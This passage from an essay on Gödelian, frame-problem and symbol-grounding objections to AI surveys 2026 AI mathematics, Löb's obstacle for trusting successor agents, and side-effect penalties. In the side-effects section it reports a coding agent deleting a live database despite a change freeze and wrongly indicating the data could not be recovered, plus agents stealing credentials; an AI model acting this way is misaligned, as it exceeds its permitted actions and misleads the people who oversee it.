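Cheng describes a more general obstacle, which is that no mechanical procedure can determine which machines produce consistent sets of theorems. Suppose a program carried out Lucas's recipe, answering every consistent machine by asserting a sentence that the machine can't prove. Some machine outputs exactly the program's assertions. If those assertions were consistent, the program would have to answer that machine too, by asserting a sentence that the program doesn't assert. So the assertions must be inconsistent. Lucas could reply that he doesn't follow a mechanical recipe, but that would assume what he was trying to prove.

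### Gödel's disjunction and the new argument

Gödel argued in 1951 that his theorems support a more cautious conclusion. Either no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that even such a mind could never prove, or both. Suppose some machine matches the mind exactly and both produce only truths. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a truth that the machine can't prove, so the mind can't prove it either.

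Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the mind is not a machine but didn't think he could prove it. He saw that a machine might be equivalent to human mathematical reasoning, as long as people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

Koellner makes this precise with a formal theory of truth, provability in a given system, and what an idealised mind can prove. In this theory one can prove Gödel's disjunction, but not that the mind surpasses every machine. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that an idealised mathematician could even know that she is equivalent to some machine, as long as she doesn't know which one. Lucas and Penrose's first argument soundly supports the conclusion that we cannot know which machine we are, but they mistook this for the conclusion that we are not a machine.

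Penrose's new argument does not require the mathematician to recognise a particular system as sound, but it does require her to apply the word "true" to everything she can establish, including claims about what is true and about what she can establish. If the use of "true" is unrestricted, paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" make the argument's premises inconsistent, and any conclusion follows from them. The usual restrictions either block one of Penrose's steps or require assumptions that someone who believes the mind is a machine can reject.

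To give Penrose's argument its best chance, Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines it in a system called DTK, which allows "true" to apply to sentences about truth without paradox and has principles for what an idealised mind can prove. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. DTK can't prove or refute either half of the disjunction, even with stronger principles about provability. Koellner also gives reasons to think that a different plausible theory of truth wouldn't help.

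This seems a stronger reply than finding a gap in the argument, because it also applies to future arguments from the same premises. However, it does not support the view that the mind *is* a machine, and a defender of Penrose could still look for new premises.

### A running program is not an ideal reasoner

Both sides of this debate discuss idealised minds and machines. Koellner grants his opponents a logically omniscient mind, which knows every truth of basic logic and everything that follows from what it knows. This assumption helps in a debate about what is possible in principle, but no person or computer satisfies it. Koellner points out that most logical truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

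Applying the Gödelian argument to real AI similarly assumes, without saying so, that a running program behaves like a logically omniscient formal agent. Lucas was right that we can describe a machine's operations with a formal system. But the theorems of that system are statements about those operations, such as "after 5,000 steps, memory cell 12 contains a 1", rather than the claims about arithmetic that the machine prints. The description can therefore be consistent even if the machine prints "7 × 8 = 54".

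Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its rules are mechanical, it includes enough arithmetic, and as far as anyone knows its logic is consistent. So the theorem applies, and some sentences can't be proved or refuted in Lean. A language model also runs mechanically and can do arithmetic, but it may assert something in one conversation and deny it in another, and it doesn't assert everything that follows from its other assertions. The theorem therefore doesn't limit which true sentences the model can produce. Human mathematicians are inconsistent in the same way, and whether they run mechanically is the point in dispute.

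Even for Lean, the theorem is only a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that any particular problem mathematicians care about is out of reach. We have to look at what machines have done to find out how much mathematics they can do.

### AI's mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth motion could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that smooth motion can break down. The company released a written proof and a version that anyone can check in Lean. The system used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked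 one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

A month later OpenAI released work on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company counted 63% of them as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and fourteen others needed repairs.

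On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and, using several independent checking programs, that the proof is valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists a successful check of all 175,187 modules and reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

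We now know from a proof, which an AI helped to find, that the system in Koellner's example is consistent.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students.

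How these proofs were found fits Turing's point about fallibility. The AI systems that search for proofs make mistakes, as OpenAI's withdrawals show, so they are not the consistent systems that Gödel's theorem describes. A separate checker catches the mistakes. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that several AI results without a Lean certificate had to be retracted, but none with one had yet.

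Gödel's second theorem affects the checking. Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and some people worry that its underlying logic is also flawed. If that logic is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency within Lean. The volunteers therefore used two checkers that have been proved never to accept a false proof, but that guarantee relies on set theory, so someone who doubts set theory can doubt it. This limitation did not stop anyone from settling the Riemann hypothesis.

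None of this refutes Lucas, who claimed only that each machine would be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. But it does count against taking his argument, or Penrose's, as a reason to expect computers to be poor at mathematical research. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for the defence that human experts supplied the insight. Alpöge did guide Claude for months, though, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

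Some critics now accept the results but object that they come without understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it, and gain insight from it. Alpöge's proof is hard to defend by that standard, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson likewise expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

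This is a reasonable view about what mathematics is for, but as an objection to AI's capability, it shifts the question from finding correct proofs to explaining them. Explanation is also a task, so a critic could predict that AI will remain unable to turn such proofs into something people can follow. Gödel's theorems don't support that prediction, and we would have to test it by asking mathematicians whether AI's explanations help them.

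### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A close relative of the second incompleteness theorem raises a problem for one approach to alignment. Suppose engineers build an agent that runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. The agent considers replacing itself with a faster successor that also uses S and follows the same rule. It seems the agent should approve, since the successor would be just as careful.

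The obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be any system that meets the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem. For any sentence P, if S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S also proves P. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even if it is sound. It can prove this only for the sentences it can already prove.

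Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves that if P has a proof in S, then P is true. Let S* be S with "P is false" added as an axiom. Then S* proves that S has no proof of P. This is equivalent to S* being consistent, because if adding "P is false" led to a contradiction, S would prove P. So S* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S* is therefore inconsistent, which means S proves P.

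The agent in the chemical plant example can't foresee every action its successor will take, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can prove that the successor will act only when S proves the action safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, it also needs the principle that whatever S proves about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this principle only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent therefore cannot in general approve a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI analysed this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

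The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. An agent that reasons in third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is sound, and one that uses second-order arithmetic can do the same for Peano arithmetic. But each successor could prove less than the one before, and engineers want an upgrade to prove more.

One response is to replace proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Such a reasoner can become confident that its axioms are consistent, and can trust its own future probabilities, without proving that either deserves trust. However,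 the algorithm is far too slow to use, many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is a theory of belief rather than a complete account of how an agent should act.

The Löbian obstacle arises only for agents that must prove an action safe before taking it. A language model produces answers through calculations learned in training, without first proving that each answer is good. Developers can likewise decide whether to release its successor by testing it, without a proof that all its reasoning is sound. Testing doesn't give them certainty, because a model that passes may still behave badly afterwards, but this problem doesn't depend on Gödel's or Löb's theorems. Some writers make the broader claim that incompleteness prevents anyone from verifying alignment at all, but the Löbian obstacle doesn't establish it.

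## The frame problem: is the difficulty in the task or in the method?

The Löbian obstacle affects only one way of building agents, and many other objections to AI may be similarly limited. Someone finds that one kind of system struggles with a task and concludes that machines can't do it. Before accepting that conclusion, we can ask whether a different kind of system would have the same difficulty.

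Multiplying XLVII by XXXVIII is hard, but a child can multiply 47 by 38, so most of the difficulty comes from the Roman numerals. One working alternative is enough to show this. It also helps to check what the alternative requires, because a new method sometimes moves a difficulty somewhere else, as it does here when the child has to memorise a multiplication table first.

The frame problem began as a minor difficulty with notation, which philosophers developed into an argument that no computer could think sensibly about an open-ended world.

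### Writing down what doesn't change

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe everyday actions in logic, so that a program could plan by proving that a series of actions would achieve a goal. In one of their examples, a man looks up a telephone number and dials it. They couldn't prove that he would get into a conversation, because their axioms didn't rule out his losing the telephone while he looked up the number. They had to add the assumption that he would still have it.

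The technical frame problem is how to describe in logic what actions change without having to write down everything they don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving things changes their colour. To get the obvious answer, we have to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object preserves its colour and that painting it preserves its position.

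The number of frame axioms grows quickly. A description with 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change has 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts, 500 pairs involve a change, and the other 99,500 each need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count about twice as many because they use separate statements for facts that stay true and facts that stay false. Somebody has to think of all these statements, and the program has to reason with them efficiently.

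It would be much easier to have one general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. A program using this rule must be able to withdraw conclusions. For example, it should conclude that an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, but take this back on learning that the object landed in a pot of paint. Ordinary logic can't express the rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore invented "nonmonotonic" logics, which let a program draw conclusions by default and retract them later.

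### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy's own proposal was to treat changes as abnormal. Under his main axiom, a fact stays true through an event unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. The program considers only histories with a minimal set of abnormalities. A set is minimal if no possible history avoids one or more of its abnormalities without adding a new one.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. The axioms state that loading a gun makes it loaded and that a shot from a loaded gun kills. They don't mention any effect of waiting, so Hanks and McDermott intended the program to conclude that the person dies.

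But two histories turn out to be minimal:

- The gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. The only abnormality is that being alive does not last through the shot.
- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. The only abnormality is that being loaded does not last through the wait.

Each history has one abnormality, but a different one, so neither rules out the other. A program that infers only what is true in every minimal history cannot determine whether the person ends up alive or dead.

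We could tell the program to prefer histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended one. Hanks and McDermott replied that this preference, rather than the logic, would then be the real theory of reasoning. They added that the preference is sometimes wrong, because if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to expect that the gun was no longer loaded. They found the same failure in two other nonmonotonic logics and concluded that all three were "inherently incapable" of this kind of reasoning.

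### One axiom per fact

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, published a solution that works in ordinary logic. It assumes that the author of a description has listed every way an action can change each fact. The author can then write a single "successor-state axiom" for each fact F:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Here s is a situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. P covers the ways a can make F true, and N covers the ways a can make F false. In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

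Brachman and Levesque give the example of whether an object is broken. An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it. Nobody needs to add that an unbroken object stays unbroken when somebody opens a door, because opening a door isn't listed as a way to break it.

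In our example with 1,000 facts, 1,000 successor-state axioms replace the 99,500 statements of non-change. Their length stays manageable because together they need to mention only 500 effects. The author also writes one axiom for each action, specifying when it is possible, and some axioms that distinguish the actions. The Yale shooting problem also disappears. A gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action didn't unload it. Waiting isn't listed as an action that unloads a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills.

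Reiter's subtitle calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)". It works only if the list of effects is complete and each action has a definite result. The basic version also leaves out simultaneous actions, continuous change and events that nobody has named. A short description can still be slow to use, because after every action a program may have to work through all 1,000 axioms to establish that 995 facts have not changed. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore accepted that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representation but proposed a different formalism for the problem of inference.

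The nonmonotonic approach recovered too. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts the history of a rule that Reiter suggested in 1980. The rule lets a program conclude that a fact remains true after an action if it was true before and assuming it still holds leads to no contradiction. The Yale shooting problem damaged this rule's reputation, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different one, about abnormality. In 1987 researchers noticed that Prolog, an existing programming language, could already do much of this kind of reasoning. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob enters it, and a Prolog program of a few lines correctly concludes that both are now there. Reiter's rule later became the basis of useful software.

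So Hanks and McDermott found a real failure but drew too broad a conclusion from it. The difficulty came from particular ways of writing the axioms, and even other logic-based methods could avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

### How does anyone know what is relevant?

Philosophers had meanwhile applied the name to a wider problem, which is how a mind finds what is relevant to its situation without checking everything it knows. The original problem concerned how to write a description. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complained that the term had come to cover objections to computational theories of mind that were "merely superficially related".

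The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has that fact in memory but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. The second robot deduces the side effects of its plans, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb goes off while it is still adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore.

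The third robot fails because it has to examine each implication before ignoring it. Dennett wanted a machine that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". Better knowledge wouldn't help by itself. He imagined giving the second robot perfect information about probabilities, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon and a 0.999996 chance that there are no live elephants in the room, but the robot would still have to find the one number that mattered.

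The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no rule could limit the search for relevant facts in advance, because anything might turn out to be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could write rules about which facts are relevant in which context, but the robot would first have to recognise the context, which again requires knowing what is relevant. Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress.

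One reply is that people also overlook things, so a robot could stop searching after a while and accept some mistakes. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain when to stop. Fast search doesn't solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to realise that bananas and mandolins are worth searching for.

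People do the task, so we know it is possible. In Dennett's example, making a midnight snack requires knowing that the turkey will travel with the plate and that beer in a glass is no longer in the bottle. He called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, likewise defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in context. A machine could therefore be very good at picking out what is relevant even if philosophers still couldn't explain how machines or people do so. The frame problem bears on capability only if the claim is that computers can't pick out what is relevant.

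### Relevance without axioms

Language models don't use frame axioms. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a model would predict badly if it treated a blue chair as turning red when someone carries it to the garden. Training therefore favours models that treat most things as staying the same, even though nobody writes this down as a rule.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention. For each word it processes, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and it computes another list, called a key, for each word it can draw on. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are only two words and they score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first contributes much more to the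 result. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) shows why this is useful with the sentence "I saw a saw", where the second and fourth words look identical but the network can tell them apart by drawing on the words around them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) credits this sensitivity to context, in much larger models, with huge leaps in progress since 2017.

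Attention avoids the wider problem in one respect, because it makes checking everything practical. In the standard design, the network compares each word with every earlier word in its input. Each comparison takes only a little arithmetic and computers can do many at once, whereas Dennett's robots had to complete a chain of logical deductions for each item. What a model learned in training is spread through the network's weights, so there is no list of facts to go through. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the problem may come back when a task involves more material than that.

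Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models with a prompt based on the frame problem. The model plays a city guide directing someone to a library. The prompt lists ten things happening in the city, such as a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and a building that might collapse. The model must decide which of them affect the route, then revise its plan when a path closes and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60 over five attempts, while several very small models scored close to zero.

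This is weak evidence about the wider problem. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers and was also one of the models tested. More importantly, the prompt supplies a short list of candidates, whereas Fodor asked how a system comes up with the candidates in the first place.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light et al., 2026) provides a better test, asking AI systems how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel and who they were. The novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings by characters who often don't understand what they are seeing. For instance, a captain writes in his ship's log that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. This seems irrelevant to the death count until a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel. All nine existing systems in the comparison failed. One kept running notes, but the sailors' deaths had dropped out of them by the time it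 reached the evidence that Dracula was on board.

Theologitis and colleagues' own system found all 13 victims. For each document, a model summarises what the document contributes to the question. It then repeats this with the summaries of all the other documents in view, so that a detail can become relevant because of something in another document. On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, the system answered 70.64% correctly. Without the summarising step, its score fell to 52.58%.

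Finding what is relevant is therefore still difficult, but the difficulty now affects how often systems are right and how much they cost. The system doesn't meet Fodor's challenge on his own terms, since it reads every document at least twice. Its special procedure isn't essential either, since Anthropic's Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, scored 70% on CorpusQA with the Sonnet 5 model, although it cost 3.7 times as much. Both still got about three in ten questions wrong.

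Long tasks are another test, because the amount an agent could attend to keeps growing as it works. If the wider problem were a fundamental barrier, we would expect agents to get stuck on tasks that weren't short and self-contained. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem after working on it for days. These tasks were mostly in software and mathematics and had clear criteria for success, so success at them doesn't show how well an agent would run a household.

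Some writers still see a barrier. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that basic attention lacks the separate gate that the human brain seems to have for holding and releasing information. But the system that kept running notes on *Dracula* could hold information and still discarded the wrong things, so a gate is useful only with some way to determine what to keep. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), a work on how translators think, holds that keeping an internal model of a complex world up to date would take an impossible amount of computing power. This claim applies to language models only if they have such internal models, and in that case their competent translations count against it.

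The technical frame problem limited what systems that reason from explicit axioms could do. The wider problem is a reason to expect mistakes when relevant facts lie far apart, but it is no longer much reason to think that computers can't cope with open-ended situations.

### What an instruction leaves out

A person giving an instruction has a problem much like McCarthy and Hayes's. If they ask for changes to five facts out of 1,000, they usually want most of the other 995 left alone, but they can't list them all. This part of the frame problem remains, and it bears on alignment. "The vase stays whole" is a prediction of an action's effect in a logical description, but an unstated requirement in an instruction, so a system could correctly predict that the vase will break and still break it.

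Researchers call unwanted changes of this kind side effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. This is a small example of Russell's point about variables missing from an objective. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't anticipate every object in every room.

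An impact penalty is an attempt to cover all these things at once. The designers subtract from the robot's reward a measure of how much it has changed the world, multiplied by a weight that reflects how much they care about side effects:

score = reward − weight × impact

Suppose the direct route earns a reward of 10 and the slower route around the vase earns 8. Moving the box changes four facts on either route, and the direct route also breaks the vase, which makes five. If impact is the number of changed facts and w is its weight, the direct route scores 10 − 5w and the detour scores 8 − 4w. The detour beats the direct route only if w is more than 2, but then the detour's score is below zero and the robot does best by staying where it is, so no weight makes it move the box without breaking the vase. The designers could exempt the four changes that the job requires, and then any weight above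 2 would protect the vase, but they would have to specify those changes for every job.

The number of changes also depends on what we count as a fact. Fodor made this point about the frame problem by inventing the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge changes a huge number of facts about fridgeons. Nobody would want a robot to leave a fridge on for that reason, but to count changes to vases and not to fridgeons, its designers need some idea of what people care about, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

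More careful measures reduce this dependence. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase rules out any goal that needs it intact, so the agent has a reason not to break it even if no one has mentioned vases. The penalty worked in small simulated worlds, even when the other goals were chosen at random.

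The choice of comparison also matters, as Victoria Krakovna and colleagues discuss in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If the designers penalise every difference from the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people, such as someone eating their lunch. If the designers instead penalise differences from what would have happened without the agent, it may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might then put it back, because the vase would have fallen off and broken if the agent had done nothing.

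Developers of language-model agents mostly rely on what the model has learned about people's unstated wishes. The model needs capability to have that knowledge and alignment to act on it. The agents Suleyman described stole credentials, which their objective didn't mention. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

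Even an explicit instruction may not be enough. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent's messages had indicated that he couldn't. The agent may have failed to recognise that the freeze was relevant, or it may have taken the freeze into account and deleted the database anyway. Its own explanation, that it had "panicked", is poor evidence either way.

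Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. Access controls like this resemble Reiter's solution. An engineer attaches one rule to each database, naming the few programs that may change it, instead of listing everything that each action must leave alone. The rule works whatever information or goals the agent has, as long as the agent can't get around it. But engineers have to think of what needs protecting, and an agent needs permission to change some things to be useful. People still depend on the agent to leave the right things alone among those it is allowed to change.

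## Symbol grounding: can the missing ingredient come by another route?

According to many objections to AI, machines lack something that people have, such as a body or senses. Even if they do, this limits what machines can do only if nothing else can do the same job. For example, yeast makes bread rise by giving off carbon dioxide, but baking soda mixed with buttermilk does too, so a baker without yeast can still make a loaf that rises. However, the soda doesn't replace the flavour that yeast gives bread. The test is therefore to list each job the missing ingredient does and look for a substitute for it.

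In the symbol grounding problem, the missing ingredient is a connection between a machine's symbols and the things they stand for, which philosophers call reference. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both refer to the city. People seem to get reference by seeing, hearing and handling things, which a system that receives only text can't do.

### The Chinese-only dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up the word for "zebra" leads to the symbols for "horse" and "stripes", and looking those up leads to more symbols. A learner who already speaks another language might manage, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts using a first language and some knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language would keep moving from symbol to symbol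 without learning what any of them meant, and Harnad thought that giving this learner all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

His target was programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He regarded the frame problem as a symptom of their condition: a programmer could keep adding facts about telephones, but because nothing connected those facts to telephones, the program would eventually conclude something absurd. Searle had used the gap between syntax and semantics to argue that no program could be sufficient for a mind. Harnad was more hopeful, and sketched a solution in three stages:

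1. The system stores copies of what objects project onto its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. These let it judge how alike two things look.
2. It learns which features reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to them. Harnad suggested a neural network for this stage.
3. It combines names that already have this sensory backing. If "horse" and "stripes" have it, then "zebra" can inherit it from the description "horse with stripes", and the system could recognise the first zebra it ever saw.

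Most words therefore don't need direct contact with the world, as long as some do.

In a footnote, Harnad wrote that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance that AI researchers want, the researchers would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but he treated this as an open empirical question.

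### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made a much firmer claim about performance. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to get across with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation because it encounters only the expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without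 being detected, because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller expected it to fail.

They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" They argue that more text wouldn't solve the problem, because people always have new things to say and no system could memorise a reply to each.

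This is a prediction about capability, and it has done badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller could reply that those models were no longer trained on text alone. They had said that their argument doesn't cover systems that also learn from photographs, or from data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate, and most leading models now learn from images and human ratings as well as text. That defence of the principle is fair, but it makes the principle much less useful for predicting what AI can do, because developers can add the other kinds of data.

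They also considered a system that sees only separate texts in two languages, yet learns to translate between them as well as systems trained on paired translations. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and that the surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, "no meaning" is no longer a claim about what a system will fail to do.

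### What text-trained systems represent

The octopus argument still raises a good factual question about how much of the world's structure a system can recover from text. Several experiments have tested this by looking at models' internal states as well as their answers.

Colour is a convenient case because scientists have mapped it so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested 18 common colour words in three language models trained only on text. They put each word into 366 sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computed for it. Then they checked whether words with similar vectors named colours that look similar.

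They did, to a modest degree. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the best match for the model BERT in these sentences was 0.24. This means roughly that if we take sets of three colours and ask, for example, whether red is closer to orange or to green, BERT's vectors agree with human vision about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the significant matches disappeared.

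In a second test, a simple formula predicted the positions of 330 colour samples from the models' vectors. With BERT's vectors, it explained about 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when the colours were shuffled. But human eyesight had already supplied some of the answer, because the researchers represented each sample by averaging the vectors for the names that 51 people had given it. Counts of which words occur near each other did nearly as well as BERT, at 70 to 72 points.

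The results for directions were clearer. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick made small grids from text characters. They showed models a few labelled examples, such as a grid with its one special character near the left edge and the label "left", then asked about directions the examples hadn't covered. Smaller models failed, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could often answer correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that each direction pointed somewhere new. It had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

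The most thorough of the early experiments used the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. Each square was just an arbitrary label. After training, about 99.99% of the moves it suggested were legal. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read a network that hadn't been trained on Othello.

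A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. Its suggested moves changed to suit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position compared with 2.68 without the edit. The network had learned an internal representation that works like a board and was using it to choose moves.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes similar edits in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A team at Anthropic gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before answering "Austin", the model activated internal features associated with Texas. When the team replaced these with features associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

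But good predictions don't always come from a good model of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on the paths of planets. The network predicted the paths well, but when they trained it further to calculate the forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. It seems to have learned shortcuts that were useful for little besides predicting paths.

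So text can partly replace the senses in at least one way, by supplying information about how things are arranged. This is not very mysterious, since people with working senses wrote the text. Experiments like these are needed to find out how much a particular system has picked up, and the answer varies.

### Is structure enough for reference?

A system can match the world's structure without referring to the world. Suppose it has learned the distances between towns along a straight road running from west to east. A map with the westernmost town on the left fits those distances, but so does its mirror image, so the distances alone don't determine which end of the map stands for west. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that such matches are easy to find, so reference requires more than a match.

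They also separate reference from four other things that people call grounding: links from a word to sensory images, to other words, to stored facts, and to what a conversation partner means by it. Each connects one representation to another without explaining how any representation connects to the world. Adding cameras doesn't automatically help. They imagine a network trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. Despite all that sensory data, it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text.

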